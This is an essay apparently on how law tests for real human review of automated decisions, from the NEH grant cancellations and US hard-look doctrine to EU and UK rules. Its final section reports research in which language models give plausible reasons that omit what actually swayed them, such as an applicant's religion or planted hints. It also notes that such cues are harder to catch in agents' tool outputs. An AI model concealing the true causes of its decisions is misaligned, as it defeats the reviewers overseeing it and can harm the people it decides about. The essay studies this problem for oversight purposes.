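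McDonald objected in an email to Fox on 1 April, writing that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component. But he conceded in the same email, "as you've made clear, it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They drafted the letters, and Fox sent them from an address outside the agency. Each letter ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", but McDonald testified that he had not typed it. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

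McDonald nevertheless testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, because he could not explain why some grants were on the "keep" list and others were not. She called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". His name still obscures who made the decision. Collins (2026) writes in an Associated Press report on the ruling, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, that McDonald sent the letters, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says that he cancelled the grants.

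Lack of information explains only part of this. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model gives up control because she does not know enough, and takes it back as soon as she does. McDonald knew enough about some of the grants to say that cancelling them was wrong, but it made no difference. The approval step at the NEH fails the test that Deng and colleagues applied to software, which was to reject an action and see whether it happened anyway.

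### What the first 27 documents left out

For months, the court could not see any of this. An agency must produce the record when someone challenges its decision, meaning the documents and data that were before the decision-maker. The government first produced 27 documents, according to McMahon, though a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, gives the number as 23. All of them came from the NEH. None showed who had chosen the grants or how, and none mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT.

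The effect on the case was large. In July 2025 the same judge temporarily blocked the cancellations because they probably violated the right to free speech. But she held that, on the documents she had then, the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority. Ten months later she found that the evidence allowed only one conclusion, that DOGE had acted without authority.

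In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to produce material from everyone who had contributed to the decision, including DOGE. She also overruled its objections to letting the plaintiffs question NEH and DOGE staff under oath. In January the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheets of ChatGPT's answers and the exchanges between McDonald and Fox. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched for the documents in good faith and had wrongly told the court that the first record was complete.

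The 1941 *Morgan* ruling shields an official's reasoning from inquiry. The plaintiffs here asked whether the official had made the decision at all, and the emails settled that question with little need to explore his thoughts. Courts rarely get a signed admission that the decision belongs to someone else. If Fox had made his requests by telephone, or McDonald had kept his objections to himself, the letters and the presumption of regularity might have been enough to sustain the claim that the chairman had decided.

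### Why the cancellations were unlawful

The first of McMahon's three grounds was that people with no power over the grants had cancelled them. Congress gave authority over the agency's grants to the chairperson and gave DOGE none. The President's own orders describe DOGE's teams as advising the heads of agencies, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". An executive order could not have given DOGE more authority, because a president cannot transfer a power that Congress has placed elsewhere. McMahon acknowledged that the statute's rule about waiting for the council applies to awarding grants and not to ending them, so the case did not depend on a missed consultation.

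The second ground is freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for private people's scholarship and writing, and the government may not withdraw that support because it dislikes the views it thinks the work expresses. By McMahon's count, 1,057 of the grants ended only because somebody had labelled them as DEI. Others ended because they dated from the Biden administration, which she treated as a penalty for political association.

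The third is equal protection. Fox's search terms and many of ChatGPT's answers picked out projects because they concerned people of a particular race, religion or sex. Fox said a film about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust counted as DEI because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination of this kind. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so the decisions were the government's own. Under this reasoning, the software cannot be the decision-maker. If the person with formal authority did not make the decision, the court looks for whoever set up the software and acted on its output.

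The three grounds separate authorization from the content of the decision. DOGE's staff would have had no authority to cancel the grants even if they had picked only ones that any expert would have cancelled. McDonald had that authority, but the cancellations would still have violated the Constitution if he had picked the same grants himself for the same reasons. The court did not need to decide whether any project deserved its money, or even whether the labels were accurate. It also left open the claim that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, because recent emergency orders from the Supreme Court have cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about grants.

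The ruling is not final, because the government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The government had argued before McMahon that disputes over grants are contract claims and belong in a specialist court. A higher court could accept that argument without disagreeing with McMahon about who made the decisions. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a plaintiff, told grantees that the government must obey the ruling in the meantime. The agency had started to restore the grants by the end of June, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. ACLS has also appealed, over NEH offices and programmes that the government closed.

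### Relying on expert advice

Heads of the NEH commonly accept other people's choices. Adam Wolfson, who has also been acting chairman, testified that chairs accept the advisory council's recommendations more than 90% of the time. They too have formal authority over many outcomes that others have effectively settled.

Ordinarily, panels of experts read each application, staff then make their own recommendation, and the council reviews it before the chair sees it. Wolfson said that chairs agree so often because they trust this process. Congress provided for the council to advise the chair, who can reject that advice. In 2025, by contrast, the people making the choices had read a few lines about each project, no law gave them a role in the decision, and the chairman's disagreement had no effect.

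So the chair's signature, like that of any reviewer who defers to an earlier one, may add almost nothing to the evidence in either case. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how good the earlier review was. Wolfson's figure is one official's estimate of how often chairs agreed with the experts, so it does not measure how often the experts were right.

A manager who approves nearly every payment an AI agent proposes could be deciding or only signing. If a separate check has compared each payment with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and she can stop any payment, she can reasonably rely on that check. If the request rests only on the agent's own summary, her approval adds little beyond her signature.

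### Legal tests of human involvement

Several legal systems now try to distinguish real human involvement from nominal involvement. The test can be whether a person was present at all, was competent to judge the case, had the power to refuse, or actually affected the result. McDonald would easily have passed the first two tests and, on paper, the third.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. In guidelines finalized in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the rule by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant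 data. Having an employee click "confirm" is therefore not enough to escape the rule, even though it would be if "solely" were read literally.

Amsterdam's appeal court applied this to Uber in 2023. The company had shut several drivers out of its app after software flagged suspected fraud, and it said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had. The burden of proof fell on the company, whereas American courts presume that officials have done their job.

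Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay loans, and a bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

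This is close to a legal definition of real authority. The bank had the right to decide, but the score settled the result, so the law treats the score as the decision. The Court worried that treating only the bank as the decider would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. But the test does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for relying on a score, since a bank can draw strongly on an excellent score or a useless one.

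The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the definition must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to predict things like a person's reliability or health. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but it lets ministers add detail by regulation. Earlier guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says that reviewers should weigh the software's recommendation together with other factors, have the authority and competence to go against it, and not apply it as a matter of routine. The test matters less than it did before, because companies may now generally make solely automated decisions if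 they tell people and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as medical records.

These data protection rules cover decisions about individual people. They would apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but usually not to one that pays a company's suppliers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 and the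 Act's logging duty both apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

These requirements concern what the overseer is able to do. An organization could meet them with a trained employee and a working stop button, even if the employee has not disagreed with the system in a year. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification keeps one reviewer from copying the other, but the same blurred photograph may still mislead both.

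Canada's Federal Court has taken a different approach in immigration cases. Immigration officers use Chinook, a tool that shows them information from many visa applications in a spreadsheet and helps them write notes. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian businessman who had been refused a work permit argued that software had made the decision. The court accepted that software had assembled some of the material, but found on the evidence that an officer had made the decision. The judge then asked only whether the decision was reasonable on the record. He wrote that setting aside a reasonable decision because of the software would "elevate process over substance".

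The ruling has a point. If the evidence in the file supports the officer's reasons, the applicant has not obviously lost anything because a spreadsheet helped to organize that evidence. But this reasoning holds only if the record shows what influenced the officer. In the humanities case, the first 27 documents contained no trace of the software that had produced many of the reasons, so a court reviewing the cancellations on those documents alone would have misunderstood how the decisions were made.

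Each of these tests would let some empty approvals through:

| Rule | What it mainly tests | An empty approval that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| *Morgan* cases | Whether the official considered the evidence, which courts usually presume | An official signs without reading, and no document reveals it. |
| Humanities grants ruling | Power to decide, in law and in practice | An official who is free to refuse signs whatever his staff recommend. |
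| Article 22 and its guidelines | Competence and power | A qualified reviewer opens every file but is too rushed to question the software. |
| *SCHUFA* judgment | Effect of the software on the result | A lender often departs from the score, but for no good reason. |
| UK "meaningful human involvement" | Effect of profiling, with competence and power in the guidance | A reviewer considers other factors but does not understand them. |
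| Article 14 of the AI Act | Competence and power | A trained overseer never uses the stop button. |
| Canadian immigration rulings | Presence, then whether the decision is reasonable | An officer adopts plausible reasons without checking them. |

Tests of effect are the hardest to satisfy with a formality, because someone has to show that the human changes some outcomes. A regulator could ask a company how often its reviewers depart from the software's recommendation and what happens when they do. But changing outcomes does not necessarily improve them. A reviewer who overturned 10% of recommendations at random would change outcomes without judging whether any recommendation was right.

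## Hard-look review of records and reasons

A reviewer can judge a decision, and not just whether a human took part in it, by examining the reasons for it without making the decision again. American courts do this when they take a hard look at a government agency's decision, which goes further than checking whether the agency followed the correct procedure.

Suppose an official refuses a man's claim for a disability benefit. Someone checking the procedure would confirm that the official had the power to refuse and told the man how to appeal. Someone remaking the decision would read the medical reports and decide whether he is disabled. A court taking a hard look would read the same reports, but only to see whether the official had addressed them and given a reason that fits them.

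### *Chenery* and the reasons given at the time

The rule that courts judge an agency's decision only by the agency's own reasons comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company was reorganizing under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. While the SEC was considering the plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 preferred shares. The latest plan would have converted their holdings into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC accepted that they had bought openly and at a fair price. It still made them give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, because it thought earlier court decisions barred managers from trading in their company's shares during a reorganization.

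The Court found no such rule in those decisions. The SEC also argued in court that a strict rule was wise because managers largely control the timing of a reorganization. This may have been a good reason, but the SEC had not relied on it when it made the order, so the Court would not uphold the order on that basis.

Courts uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. By contrast, as Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, they uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated, and affirm lower courts that reached the right result for the wrong reason. Justice Frankfurter explained the difference in the *Chenery* opinion. An appeals court that corrects a lower court's legal reasoning is doing its own job, and sending the case back would waste time. But Congress had asked the SEC to judge what was fair to investors, and a court that supplied a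 better reason would be making that judgment in the SEC's place.

The SEC reconsidered, explained from its own experience why managers should not profit from such purchases, and refused again to let them convert their shares. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. The first ruling, four years earlier, did not change the result for the managers, but it forced the SEC to defend a policy of its own in terms clear enough that a court did not have "to guess at the theory" behind it.

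Judging an agency by its original reasons requires some record of them. The Supreme Court had no such record in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane highway through a large Memphis park, which the law allowed only if there was no feasible and prudent alternative. He had made no formal findings, and the lower courts relied on sworn statements that officials had written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court did not require formal findings, but it held that these statements were an inadequate basis for review. It sent the case back for a judge to examine the full record that had been before the Secretary.

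Under the opinion, judges had to decide whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and whether it had made "a clear error of judgment". Their inquiry had to be "searching and careful", but they could not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. Judges soon disagreed about how to meet both requirements.

### Bazelon and Leventhal on scientific evidence

According to the D.C. Bar, Congress passed 182 regulatory laws and created 24 agencies between 1966 and 1981. Many of the resulting disputes went to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), two of its judges, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, argued about how to handle such disputes.

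The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol to an average of half a gram per gallon over five years. Lead is toxic in high concentrations, but the effect of car exhaust was hard to isolate because people also take in lead from food and old paint. A study of seven cities found no significant correlation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. EPA attributed this partly to differences in diet and relied on comparisons within each metropolitan area, where city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. It also cited a study of one neighbourhood, in which women living 3.7 metres from a major highway had about a third more lead in their blood than those living at least 38 metres away.

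A panel of three judges annulled the rule, with one dissent. The full court then upheld it by five votes to four. Bazelon and Leventhal both voted to uphold it, but they disagreed about how closely judges should examine such studies. Bazelon's argument runs as follows:

1. Judges are not trained in the relevant science, so their review of technical evidence is "dangerously unreliable".
2. If they weigh the evidence anyway, judges of opposing views will reach plausible but simplistic conclusions about it.
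3. Good procedures bring out the facts and expose an agency's reasoning to scientists and the public.
4. Courts should therefore concentrate on securing good procedures, and the less they understand the evidence, the less they should interfere with the agency's view of it.

Leventhal started from the reason for having judicial review at all:

1. Congress gives agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts will stop them from acting irrationally or outside the law.
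2. A judge who does not understand the evidence cannot tell whether a decision is irrational.
3. Judges can learn enough for this purpose. They already do so in patent cases, and reviewing an agency takes less knowledge than deciding a technical question themselves.
4. Courts should therefore study the evidence but uphold any rational decision, including ones they would not have made.

The case supports Bazelon's second premise, since the panel and the full court considered the same studies and reached opposite results. Leventhal agreed that the panel had made a mistake, but he blamed confusion about its role rather than scientific ignorance. In his view, the panel should have asked whether EPA's reading of the studies was rational, but it substituted its own.

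Bazelon's third premise leaves a gap, because a court can make EPA publish its evidence, receive criticism and reply, but somebody still has to judge whether the reply answers the criticism. The manufacturers objected that the comparison between cities showed no effect, and EPA replied that people in different cities eat different things. A judge who knows nothing about how lead gets into the blood can confirm that EPA replied, but she cannot tell whether the reply explains the result or evades the objection. If she would uphold the rule either way, her ruling is no evidence that EPA answered the objection. Leventhal called this kind of review a "charade" and thought it would be better to have no review at all. Bazelon expected scientists and the public to judge the reply, but they cannot strike down a rule.

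Judges need to know more science to catch some mistakes than others. Anyone who knows that diet is the largest source of lead for most people can see why EPA preferred to compare people who probably ate similar food. An error in the statistics would have been much harder for a judge to notice.

Two years later, in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), a case about nuclear power, the Supreme Court ruled out part of Bazelon's approach. *Dodging Chevron's Redux* (Bolinder, 2026) recounts that the Court barred judges from imposing procedures beyond those the law requires just because they think them best. Judges must also review the record as it stood when the agency closed it, since otherwise no decision would ever be final. A judge could no longer order EPA to let manufacturers cross-examine its scientists just because she thought it should have done so, but she could still read the evidence and the reasons,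 as Leventhal recommended.

### The withdrawn car-restraint rule

The leading example of hard-look review is Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit "passive restraints", which protect occupants without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

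NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict even a five-point rise in belt use. It withdrew the whole rule, concluding that it was not worth its cost of about $1 billion and might turn the public against safety measures.

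White listed four faults that normally make an agency's decision arbitrary. He did not go through them one by one, but they fit the case roughly as follows:

| Fault | The withdrawn rule |
|---|---|
| The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. | The Court did not find this. NHTSA could consider costs, though Congress wanted safety to come first. |
| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. | NHTSA never considered requiring airbags alone. |
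| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence. | NHTSA worried that belts people cannot detach would trap them after a crash. In 1978 it had accepted that one such design let them out easily. |
| The decision is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view. | The Court did not find this, and it left NHTSA to reconsider. |

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had not adequately explained why it did not require airbags. NHTSA withdrew the rule because it thought detachable belts would not work, but it still believed that airbags would. That was a reason to remove those belts as an option and keep the rule, yet NHTSA never discussed requiring airbags in its explanation. The lawyers defending the withdrawal suggested some reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but White rejected these under *Chenery* because NHTSA had not given them itself.

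The lawyers also argued that making NHTSA consider airbags would impose an extra procedure, which *Vermont Yankee* forbids. White answered that the Court was not requiring any specific procedure, and that an agency need not discuss every alternative anyone could think of. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because its own rule already included them and it had judged them effective.

The justices split five to four on detachable belts. Surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the tested cars had a device that stopped them from starting with the belt undone, and because their buyers were not typical. White accepted this as a matter for NHTSA's expertise, but he thought the agency had overlooked that a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached,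 keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes, so inertia might turn many of them into regular users. NHTSA could decide whether it would, but it had to address the question and could not simply recite "substantial uncertainty".

Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation was good enough. NHTSA expected a small increase in belt use and did not think it worth the cost. He added that a new president's officials may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from their predecessors. White and Rehnquist applied the same test to the same record but disagreed about whether one consideration was important enough to need an answer.

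After the remand, the Department of Transportation adopted a rule requiring passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a later Department of Justice brief. Unlike the SEC, which reached its original result again after remand, the transportation department reached a different one. Neither case shows whether the second decision was better than the first.

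### The case for gentler review

In *Baltimore Gas*, a nuclear waste case decided in the same term as *State Farm*, the Supreme Court remarked that courts must generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Elliott (2021) thinks this was probably just a rebuke to Bazelon, who had joined the decision under review despite his own calls for restraint. He complains that lower courts have since expanded a passing remark into a broad doctrine.

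In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) argue that *Baltimore Gas* is a better guide to the law than *State Farm*. They count 64 cases since 1982 in which the Supreme Court ruled on whether an agency had been arbitrary, and agencies won 92% of them. That figure is weaker evidence of gentle review than it seems, because agencies that expect a hard look may explain themselves better, and the Court chooses which cases to hear.

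Their arguments of principle are more persuasive. The first is that agencies have limited time, money and information. Comparing another alternative or waiting for another study uses time or money, so a sensible agency may choose a policy without comparing it with every feasible option. The second is that experts know things they cannot easily put into words, and explaining such knowledge to a generalist always distorts it, so a good decision may come with a poor explanation. Gersen and Vermeule would have courts annul a decision only if the agency cannot justify it even as a response to these limits.

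*State Farm* already allows for much of the argument about limited resources. White accepted that agencies must often act on incomplete evidence, but asked them to explain why they had not looked for more. An agency could answer that another study would take three years and people would suffer in the meantime. Bolinder notes that in *FCC v. Fox* (2009) the Court refused to fault an agency for lacking data it could not obtain. The Court also held that an agency changing its policy must have good reasons for the new policy but does not have to prove it is better than the old one.

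The argument about unspoken knowledge is harder to answer, because it must sometimes be true. But an incompetent agency could make the same argument, and a court that accepted it could not distinguish that agency from one with real expertise. Nor would the argument have helped NHTSA, whose written expert view of airbags was favourable.

Strict review may also lead experts to put more of what they know into words. Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, examined court rulings on scientific challenges to EPA's national air quality standards. In the early cases, judges admitted they had no framework for assessing the science. Over the next two decades, EPA began to set out how it would weigh the evidence, and judges began to hold it to its own methods. Fisher and colleagues call the courts a "necessary irritant" in this process.

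This partly answers Bazelon, because judges do not need a scientific method of their own if they can check whether the agency followed the one it announced. But an agency can faithfully follow a bad method, as a tax authority would if its method were to audit everyone whose surname begins with K. Fisher and colleagues also call their findings preliminary. They chose the air standards because these were probably a best case, and one of the three researchers worked for EPA.

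Bolinder argues for gentler review mainly on historical grounds. Before Congress wrote "arbitrary" and "capricious" into the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, the Supreme Court used such words for decisions that looked like whims, and it held that a decision was not arbitrary merely because it was unwise. Bolinder would uphold any lawful decision that is "reasonable and reasonably explained". He thinks the Court used the right test in *State Farm* but decided the seat belt question wrongly.

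He also cites a 2007 study by Cass Sunstein and Thomas Miles, which found that judges appointed by Democrats were far more likely to uphold liberal agency decisions than conservative ones, and that the reverse was true of Republican appointees. If judges find faults mainly in decisions they dislike, an annulment is weak evidence that the reasons were bad. But agencies also change direction after elections, and a court that asks for less explanation will uphold more decisions that have little justification except politics. Bolinder accepts political motives as long as the agency stays within the law and its record supports the decision, so he objects to *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Court rejected a stated reason as a pretext.

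### The balance after *Loper Bright* and *Seven County*

Bolinder wants judges to defer to an agency only on choices that the law leaves to it, and to decide for themselves what the law means. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024). A court must now decide for itself what Congress allowed, and then ask whether the agency made a reasoned choice within those limits.

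The second step can still be demanding. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided one day before *Loper Bright*, the Court blocked a federal plan to reduce ozone pollution while lawsuits against it continued. EPA had designed the plan for more than 20 states, and commenters had asked whether its cost calculations would hold if some states dropped out. EPA had noted the problem without answering it, and the majority held that "awareness is not itself an explanation". Justice Barrett argued in dissent that the calculations did not depend on the number of states. If she was right, the Court blocked the plan because it lacked an explanation, even though providing one would not have changed the plan.

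The Court was much more deferential in *Seven County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved a new railway in Utah after preparing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit annulled the approval because the Board had not adequately addressed the effects of related oil drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed, writing that the basic principle in such cases "can be stated in a word: Deference". The environmental statute requires a detailed report but no particular result. Judges decide what "detailed" means, while the agency decides which facts are relevant and how far to trace indirect effects. This makes it harder for opponents to delay a project over trivial omissions, but also for courts to act on important ones.

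Law and judgment are not always easy to separate. Bolinder imagines a statute that lets an agency require "a reasonable number" of cleaning devices on a smokestack, where the norm is five to ten. Requiring a million would plainly be unlawful. If the agency requires 20, he thinks a court should first decide how far "reasonable" extends and defer only within that range. When *Loper Bright* returned to the lower courts, the government argued that judges should define "necessary and appropriate" but let the agency determine which measures qualify. A judge in Rhode Island upheld the monitoring rule in a companion case, citing the broad discretion those words give the agency. Bolinder, who had argued *Loper Bright* at an earlier stage, thinks this in effect restores the old deference.

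### When an AI agent refuses a benefit

A reviewer could apply the same test to a decision by an AI agent. Suppose a city gives rent grants to tenants whose income has averaged less than $2,500 a month over the past three months, excluding one-off payments. An agent refuses a tenant because payroll data show that she earned $2,100, $2,200 and $3,400, an average of $2,567. Her file also contains a letter in which her employer explains that the $3,400 includes $1,200 of back pay. Without the back pay, her average is $2,167.

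The reviewer needs the file as it was when the agent refused the grant. This means the application, the letter, the payroll data, the version of the rules in force and the results of any searches the agent ran. She also needs the reasons the agent recorded at the time. If she asks it a month later why it refused, its answer will be no better than the after-the-fact reasons NHTSA's lawyers offered in court.

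The reasons must connect each finding to a document and to the rule that makes it matter. "Payroll data show an average of $2,567, above the limit of $2,500" does this, while "Income too high" cites no document or rule. But even the fuller reason leaves out the letter. The agent might have had a good reason to disregard the letter, such as a date that did not match the payroll data, but it would have to record that reason.

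The agent should also address the alternatives already in the city's rules, as airbags were already in NHTSA's rule. If the rules allow a smaller grant or a request for more documents, the agent should explain why it chose neither. It does not have to discuss loans if the scheme has never offered them.

Each of the four faults from *State Farm* could appear in this refusal:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
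| Improper factor | The agent counts it against the tenant that she has complained about the city. |
| Important aspect ignored | The agent never mentions the letter. |
| Explanation contrary to the evidence | The agent writes that she did not explain the $3,400. |
| Implausible decision | The agent assumes that she earns $3,400 every month, although the other two figures are in front of it. |

Following *Loper Bright*, the reviewer should decide for herself whether back pay is a one-off payment, because that is a question about what the rules mean. Whether the letter is genuine is a question about evidence. Courts normally defer to an agency on such questions because Congress gave the agency the decision and because the agency knows the subject better than they do. But an AI agent has discretion only if the city has granted it, and nobody should assume that the agent is better than the reviewer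 at spotting forged letters unless somebody has tested it.

Sending the case back to the agent may also be pointless. In *Chenery* the Court could not supply a better reason because the decision belonged to the SEC. But a caseworker with the power to award grants can award this one herself, much as an appeals court can correct a lower court. Sending the case back makes more sense if the reviewer is an outside auditor without that power.

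Even a careful hard look would miss some wrong refusals. The agent could cite the payroll data accurately, do the arithmetic correctly and apply the right rule, but the data might belong to another tenant with the same name. The employer's letter might never have reached the file, and a reviewer confined to the record would not know it existed. The recorded reasons might also not be the agent's actual reasons for refusing.

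Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. The reviewer finds inadequate reasons in 50 of the wrong refusals and in 90 of the 900 right ones. She upholds 810 right refusals and 50 wrong ones, so a is 0.9, b is 0.5, and her decision to uphold a refusal has a weight of 1.8. About 6% of the refusals she upholds are wrong, compared with 10% of all refusals. She also sends back 90 refusals that were right. If the agent follows the SEC's example, it will refuse those tenants again for better reasons.

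## Reasons written by an AI system

Reviewing the reasons given for a decision is a good way to check it only if those reasons produced the decision. Suppose the agent that handles rent grants refused the tenant because of her foreign name, then wrote that her average income was above the limit. A reviewer could find the employer's letter, correct the average and award the grant without learning that her name had mattered. The agent could then refuse the next tenant with a similar name and give some other reason.

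Sometimes it doesn't matter who wrote a reason or why. For example, a correct calculation proves what a tenant earned, whoever did it. But many decisions require weighing one consideration against another, and a reviewer can often check only that the reasons given are plausible and fit the record. If the writer can find such reasons for any conclusion, the reviewer will accept them about as often for wrong decisions as for right ones, so her review will do little to filter out the wrong ones.

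### The citizenship question

In American law, a pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. A group of states and others sued because they expected the question to keep some noncitizen households from responding, which could cost the states federal money.

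Ross would have won under the usual test. Five justices held that he had considered the evidence and reasonably explained why better data was worth the risk of a lower response rate. But a different majority of five, with only Chief Justice Roberts in common, held that his explanation was not genuine.

The second majority relied on more than 12,000 pages of internal documents that the government had left out of its original record. The documents showed that Ross began working on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General,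 and Ross's staff and advisers contributed heavily to its letter. The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and upheld the order sending the decision back.

The rule is narrow. An agency may have unstated reasons, including political ones, in addition to its stated reasons, and courts still rarely inquire into an official's thinking. The Court did not hold that the decision to ask about citizenship was itself invalid.

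Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never struck down a decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared endless disputes about motives, since opponents of almost any policy can allege a bad motive. Roberts answered that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize those reasons, and that accepting invented ones would make review "an empty ritual".

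### Reasons for opposite conclusions

Ross's staff spent months finding a rationale, but a language model can write one in seconds. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, law professor Coglianese describes asking ChatGPT whether EPA should tighten its limit on ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. Coglianese points out that so much has been published about the limit that a model can assemble plausible reasons without comparing the effects of different options.

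A model can also use the same fact to justify opposite decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an overwhelming concern, and approved the other, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response cited religion as a factor. A reviewer who saw only one response would see a relevant reason that matched the file, and would probably accept it.

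The rule against pretext is poorly suited to this problem. Ross's staff left documents that showed what they were doing, but a model may omit a factor from its reasons without anyone acting in bad faith. A bank that used this model might sincerely believe it was rejecting people because of their debts.

### How often models leave out the cause

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually drove the model's output. They cannot observe this directly, so they often change one detail of the input and check whether the output changes. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of a model judging a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation will mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, a faithful explanation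 will not present the secrecy as a reason.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, acknowledge hints that influence them. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to an AI judge, the working acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The rate was only 35.5% when the hint said the model had given the same answer before.

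A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' workings but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keywords are a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But a firm that logs only an agent's final explanation may be discarding the best evidence of what influenced the agent.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that swayed it in Young's test but only 39% in a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different tests measure different notions of faithfulness, so a good score on one test does not show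 that a model's explanations are faithful in general.

Agents may be harder to monitor than models that only answer questions, because they get much of their information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 openly available models. In all of them, a cue in a tool's output was more likely to affect the answer without the model acknowledging it.

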